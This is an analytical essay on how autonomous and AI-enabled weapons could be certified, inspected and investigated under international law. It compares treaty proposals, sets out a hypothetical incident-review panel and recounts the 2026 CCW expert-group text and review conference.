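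The treaty organisation would investigate violations when states gave it a mandate. National law would punish violations and require soldiers to report them and refuse to take part. An independent group would monitor both the states and the organisation, as campaigners already do for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Some defences against missiles and shells would be exempt if people are too slow to respond and someone supervises the system.

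### Inspections or periodic reports

Gwendelynn Bills, then a law student, proposed a treaty that would regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, and offered two ways to monitor it (*LAWS unto Themselves*, *George Washington Law Review*, 2014).

The stronger proposal is an inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state must declare its stocks and their locations within 30 days and then admit inspectors. For autonomous weapons, inspectors would check that developers were equipping the weapons with software that can make the decisions the law requires. Bills does not explain how inspectors would verify this, which is the hardest part of certification even for a state examining its own weapon.

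Bills prefers the weaker option, which copies the UN Human Rights Council's periodic review. A state reports on itself, UN staff compile a second report from UN sources and a third from campaign groups, and a working group holds a hearing and publishes recommendations. Bills argues that the chemical weapons model suits a treaty meant to eliminate a weapon, whereas a treaty that permits a weapon should help states share good practice. The published report could even include advice on a weapon before anyone used it.

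The human rights review ran in four-year cycles when Bills wrote. If engineers update the munition's software every month, it could go through 48 versions between reports. A hearing could examine whether a state has a sound procedure for updates, but could not track the updates themselves.

Bills also drafted a duty to keep data for five years on each weapon's location, type, ammunition and time of release. The draft does not expressly mention camera images or the scores the software gave, which investigators would need to distinguish a software fault from a soldier's mistake.

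The draft treaty relies on two kinds of liability. States would only have to take "all appropriate measures" to make manufacturers liable for defects under national law. Bills chose this mild wording after noticing that a stricter European convention on product liability, open since 1977 and needing only three ratifications, had still not entered into force. Commanders would be criminally responsible for crimes "committed by" autonomous weapons if they should have known about them and failed to act. This provision is meant to close the gap that arises because software is not a subordinate. It does not quite succeed, because most war crimes require intent, and the draft does not specify whose intent would count when a machine "commits" one.

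### A voluntary consortium

More recently, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) recommended a standing consortium of states instead of a treaty. The consortium would write shared standards for testing AI weapons and keep revising them. The main incentive to join would be a say in those standards.

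The consortium would cover any system that cannot work without machine learning and that, with some autonomy, helps decide or advises on the use of lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. This includes decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven, which most treaty proposals leave out. The standards would set performance thresholds for unfamiliar surroundings and require members to document failures that appear only after deployment. In one of the paper's examples, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform poorly in the tropics.

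In the consortium proposed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. They also suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance. These aims conflict, because an auditor who sees only a government's summary of its own tests can verify very little. The paper does not say what would happen to a member that failed an audit, and since membership is voluntary, the member could presumably leave.

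Sharing the tests would be more valuable than sharing the standards, especially for states that buy weapons and cannot afford large trials. Suppose ten members each run 300 trials of the same munition in their own terrain and see no errors. Together, the 3,000 trials indicate with 95 per cent confidence that the average error rate across the ten settings is below 1 in 1,000. Each country's own 300 trials support only a rate below 1 in 100 in its terrain. A desert state could not rely on the shared figure unless it had reason to think that the munition works as well in deserts as elsewhere.

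| | Gubrud and Altmann | Bills (preferred option) | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Parties to a treaty that bans autonomous weapons | Parties to a treaty that regulates them | States that choose to join |
| Powers | Inspects recording devices; investigates when mandated | Holds hearings and publishes recommendations | Sets standards; could coordinate audits |
| Access to evidence | Hashes routinely, full records after a suspicious attack | Reports from the state, UN bodies and campaign groups | Mainly what members disclose about their own tests |
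| Sanctions | Penalties under national law | Manufacturers' liability and command responsibility | None proposed |

### An investigating panel under a certifying authority

None of the three designs connects certification with investigation. A certifying authority could have a review panel that examines alleged violations and can act against the certificate. No treaty has created such a panel, and the published arrangements for the American, Swedish and Dutch reviewers do not include one. NATO's board mainly writes guidance. As Goussac and Liivoja noted in the Lieber Institute article, states have no agreed verification regime for military AI.

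To illustrate how a panel might work, suppose ten states set up an authority, which certifies a munition for use in open country in daylight. One of the states then launches the munition in a war, and it hits a bus.

The state that launched the munition should have to report any unexplained attack on a civilian vehicle to the review panel. Other member states, the country where the attack happened, the manufacturer, soldiers and humanitarian groups should also be able to refer cases. If only governments could do so, the right might go unused. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another party, but none ever has. The panel would need a modest threshold for accepting a case, such as a date, a place and some reason to think this type of munition was involved.

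The panel could inspect the launch log, the stored pictures and scores, the test evidence and the conditions that the authority sent to users. It would not need the whole intelligence file, because it would decide only whether the munition performed as certified and whether soldiers used it as the certificate allowed. The panel could also use Gubrud and Altmann's hashes. If the authority sealed a hash of the software when it certified the munition, the panel could confirm that it was examining the certified version, then run the pictures through it in a secure room at the ministry.

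The panel would first have to decide what "the munition" includes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the definition that the UN expert group adopted in September, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can select and attack a target. In a network, different sensors may find the target on different days, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination forms the weapon. Sari thinks that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might then need review under Article 36, though it is unclear whether states intended this. A certificate should therefore list the sensors and data feeds that the testers used, and should not apply if the army connects others.

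The panel should be able to suspend a weapon's certificate for perhaps 30 days, even before it has found the cause of an incident, because a software fault may cause more deaths while investigators work. However, an enemy could stage incidents to ground the weapon during a battle. The panel should therefore require logs or physical evidence and suspend as little of the weapon's use as possible, for example only launches near roads. The certifying authority would make any permanent decision.

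The panel refers a case to prosecutors when the evidence suggests that someone knowingly broke the rules. The case should go first to the state's prosecutors, and to the International Criminal Court if the state will not act and the court has jurisdiction. If witnesses had to answer the panel's questions, prosecutors would need to gather evidence separately, as they did after Australia's Afghanistan inquiry.

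| Finding about the bus | Effect on the certificate | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| The certified version misread a clear picture | Suspended for every user | Only if someone hid the fault |
| The search area covered a town | Remains, with a warning to users | If the officer knew of the limit |
| The munition ran an uncertified update | Suspended for that state | If someone concealed the update |
| Someone altered the records | Suspended for that state | Yes |

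Suspension would also make later prosecutions easier. An officer who received a suspension notice and launched anyway could not honestly say, as one may after the first accident, that nobody knew the software confused buses with armour.

A panel placed under the certifying authority would have to investigate its own employer when a certified munition hits a bus, since one possible cause is that the authority should never have certified it. American civil aviation separates the two tasks, with one agency certifying aircraft and another investigating crashes. The value of this separation became clear with the Boeing 737 MAX. The certifying agency grounded it after the second fatal crash, in March 2019, but only after China, the European Union and others had done so. The states should therefore appoint the panel themselves and let it suspend a certificate without the authority's consent.

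### Why software is harder to inspect than uranium

Nuclear inspectors mainly keep track of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Producing plutonium takes large plants and a long time, and it leaves traces. Chemical weapons inspectors watched states destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of declared stocks. Both kinds of inspectors can measure physical material, and a state that gives it up cannot quickly replace it.

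The munition's software fits on a memory card. If an army owns 2,000 munitions and 5 per cent of them run an uncertified version, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the army knows the inspection date, it can load the certified version onto all 2,000 beforehand and change it back afterwards. Surprise visits would help, as would a tamper-proof log of every installation, since the army would then have to defeat the log as well.

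Chemical inspection has another advantage because possessing a chemical weapon is itself a violation. Finding an AI-enabled munition in a warehouse does not prove a violation if the treaty allows it in one mode and forbids it in another.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. This argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now. It may still hold for a new class of autonomous warship, but engineers near the front may be able to retrain a cheap drone in hours. Inspecting military AI would therefore have to be more like continuously auditing records than counting weapons.

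### Secrecy, sovereignty and false reassurance

Governments object that inspectors would learn how to fool their weapons and might pass that knowledge on. Cryptographic hashes and secure rooms reduce this risk, and a certifier mostly needs to know how often a munition makes mistakes. But the test evidence includes every error, so it also reveals the munition's weaknesses. Armed forces are right to protect this evidence, and they would probably accept inspectors from allied countries long before they accepted any from rivals. A certifier made up of allies would be easier to create, but civilians who could be hit by mistake would have less reason to trust it.

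The older objection concerns sovereignty. States that refuse a fact-finding commission after a deadly attack will not readily let foreigners switch off a weapon during a war. Gubrud and Altmann answer that inspection also benefits the state that accepts it, because its records can refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. This is a reasonable incentive for a state that expects its records to show compliance. Pressure from buyers may be a stronger one. Most countries import their weapons and cannot test them properly, so if enough of them insisted on an international certificate, manufacturers would press their own governments to allow inspections.

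A certificate could also do harm by lending the weapon legitimacy. After the attack on the bus, a minister could say that international experts had approved the munition. Soldiers might also trust the munition too much, as the experiment with West Point cadets suggests. The remedy is to publish the conditions of use, even if the test evidence stays secret. Journalists could then point out that the certificate excluded use over towns, and the minister would have to explain why the munition was over a town.

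### A ban or gradual norms

Many campaigners reject certification because they don't think a low error rate would make an autonomous weapon acceptable. Gubrud and Altmann want the law to recognise a human right not to face violence on the decision of a machine. Someone who accepts that principle will object to such a weapon however well it performs.

A ban would still require checks. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, an army could still retrain a munition to recognise soldiers on foot, and inspectors would have to look for that change. According to Gubrud and Altmann, only a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be simple to verify, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for people inside. Armies now depend on such vehicles too much to give them up.

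States can also respect a ban that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although neither ban has compliance measures. But autonomous drones that keep working under jamming might decide a war, which those weapons were unlikely to do, so states would be much more tempted to cheat. The most workable arrangement seems to be to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and to certify those that target tanks. The rule would be clear where mistakes are most dangerous, and certifiers would assess performance that testers can measure.

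In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman and the former Israeli military lawyer Daniel Reisner argued that states should apply existing law through their own reviews, share what they learned, and let common standards develop gradually through practice. They opposed a ban because automation advances in small steps, which makes it hard to decide which weapons to prohibit, and because a ban might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians.

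Letting norms develop gradually from state practice is realistic given what powerful states will accept, and it allows the rules to change with the technology. But the record since 2014 is disappointing, because few states are known to review new weapons and their positions on legal review have developed little. Norms can't easily develop from practice that governments keep secret. The argument for gradual norms would be stronger if the states that prefer them published enough about their reviews for other states to copy.

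### What the UN text says about review, testing and accountability

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The convention's group of governmental experts adopted its latest text, a set of elements for a possible instrument, on 4 September 2026.

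An earlier version, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, shows that the group was far from creating an international body. It asked states to determine whether international law would prohibit an autonomous weapon, and to further review changes that significantly affect how it selects targets. It also called for realistic simulations in testing and made exchanging experience with other states voluntary. The draft used "should" for all these measures. Article 36 would still bind the parties to Additional Protocol I, but the draft would not have extended its review duty to the United States or Israel. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that a few participants wanted review, testing and training to be obligations.

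The draft was firmer on accountability. Under it, states "must" suppress violations, have effective mechanisms to investigate incidents, and ensure that individuals answer for how they use these weapons. But the mechanisms were to be "internal", so each state would investigate itself, much as states are already expected to do under existing law.

The text became weaker as agreement approached. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair explains that he had deleted a paragraph corresponding to the December draft's rule under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have diluted existing duties. Austria and Brazil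 regretted the deletion. The chair kept another paragraph, probably the one on investigations, but shortened it to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". Armenia was pleased that the text still included legal reviews.

Human Rights Watch reported that the version adopted the next day no longer mentioned reliability, the property a certifier would measure. The text still gives negotiators a starting point. The ICRC (2026) had called the August draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, though it wanted to add the ban on targeting people.

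### The November 2026 review conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama took a proposal for treaty negotiations to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The proposal called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, and left the content of the rules to the negotiators. Magnus Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, but it is a detailed source on the talks.

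Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The draft still aimed at a protocol binding on the states that joined it.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. The conference ended on Saturday, a day late, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it. States will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

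The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it argued for weighing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Jurist reports that most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the drafters of the laws of war did not design them for automated targeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

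The new mandate is better than another open-ended discussion because it requires the group to produce a text by a deadline. But the text does not have to include inspectors, a certifier or a panel, and any government can block them. Supporters could instead negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then create a certifying authority without Russian or American consent. The authority could examine the weapons its members build and buy, and might influence manufacturers elsewhere that want to sell to them, but it would have no right to enter Russian or American test ranges.
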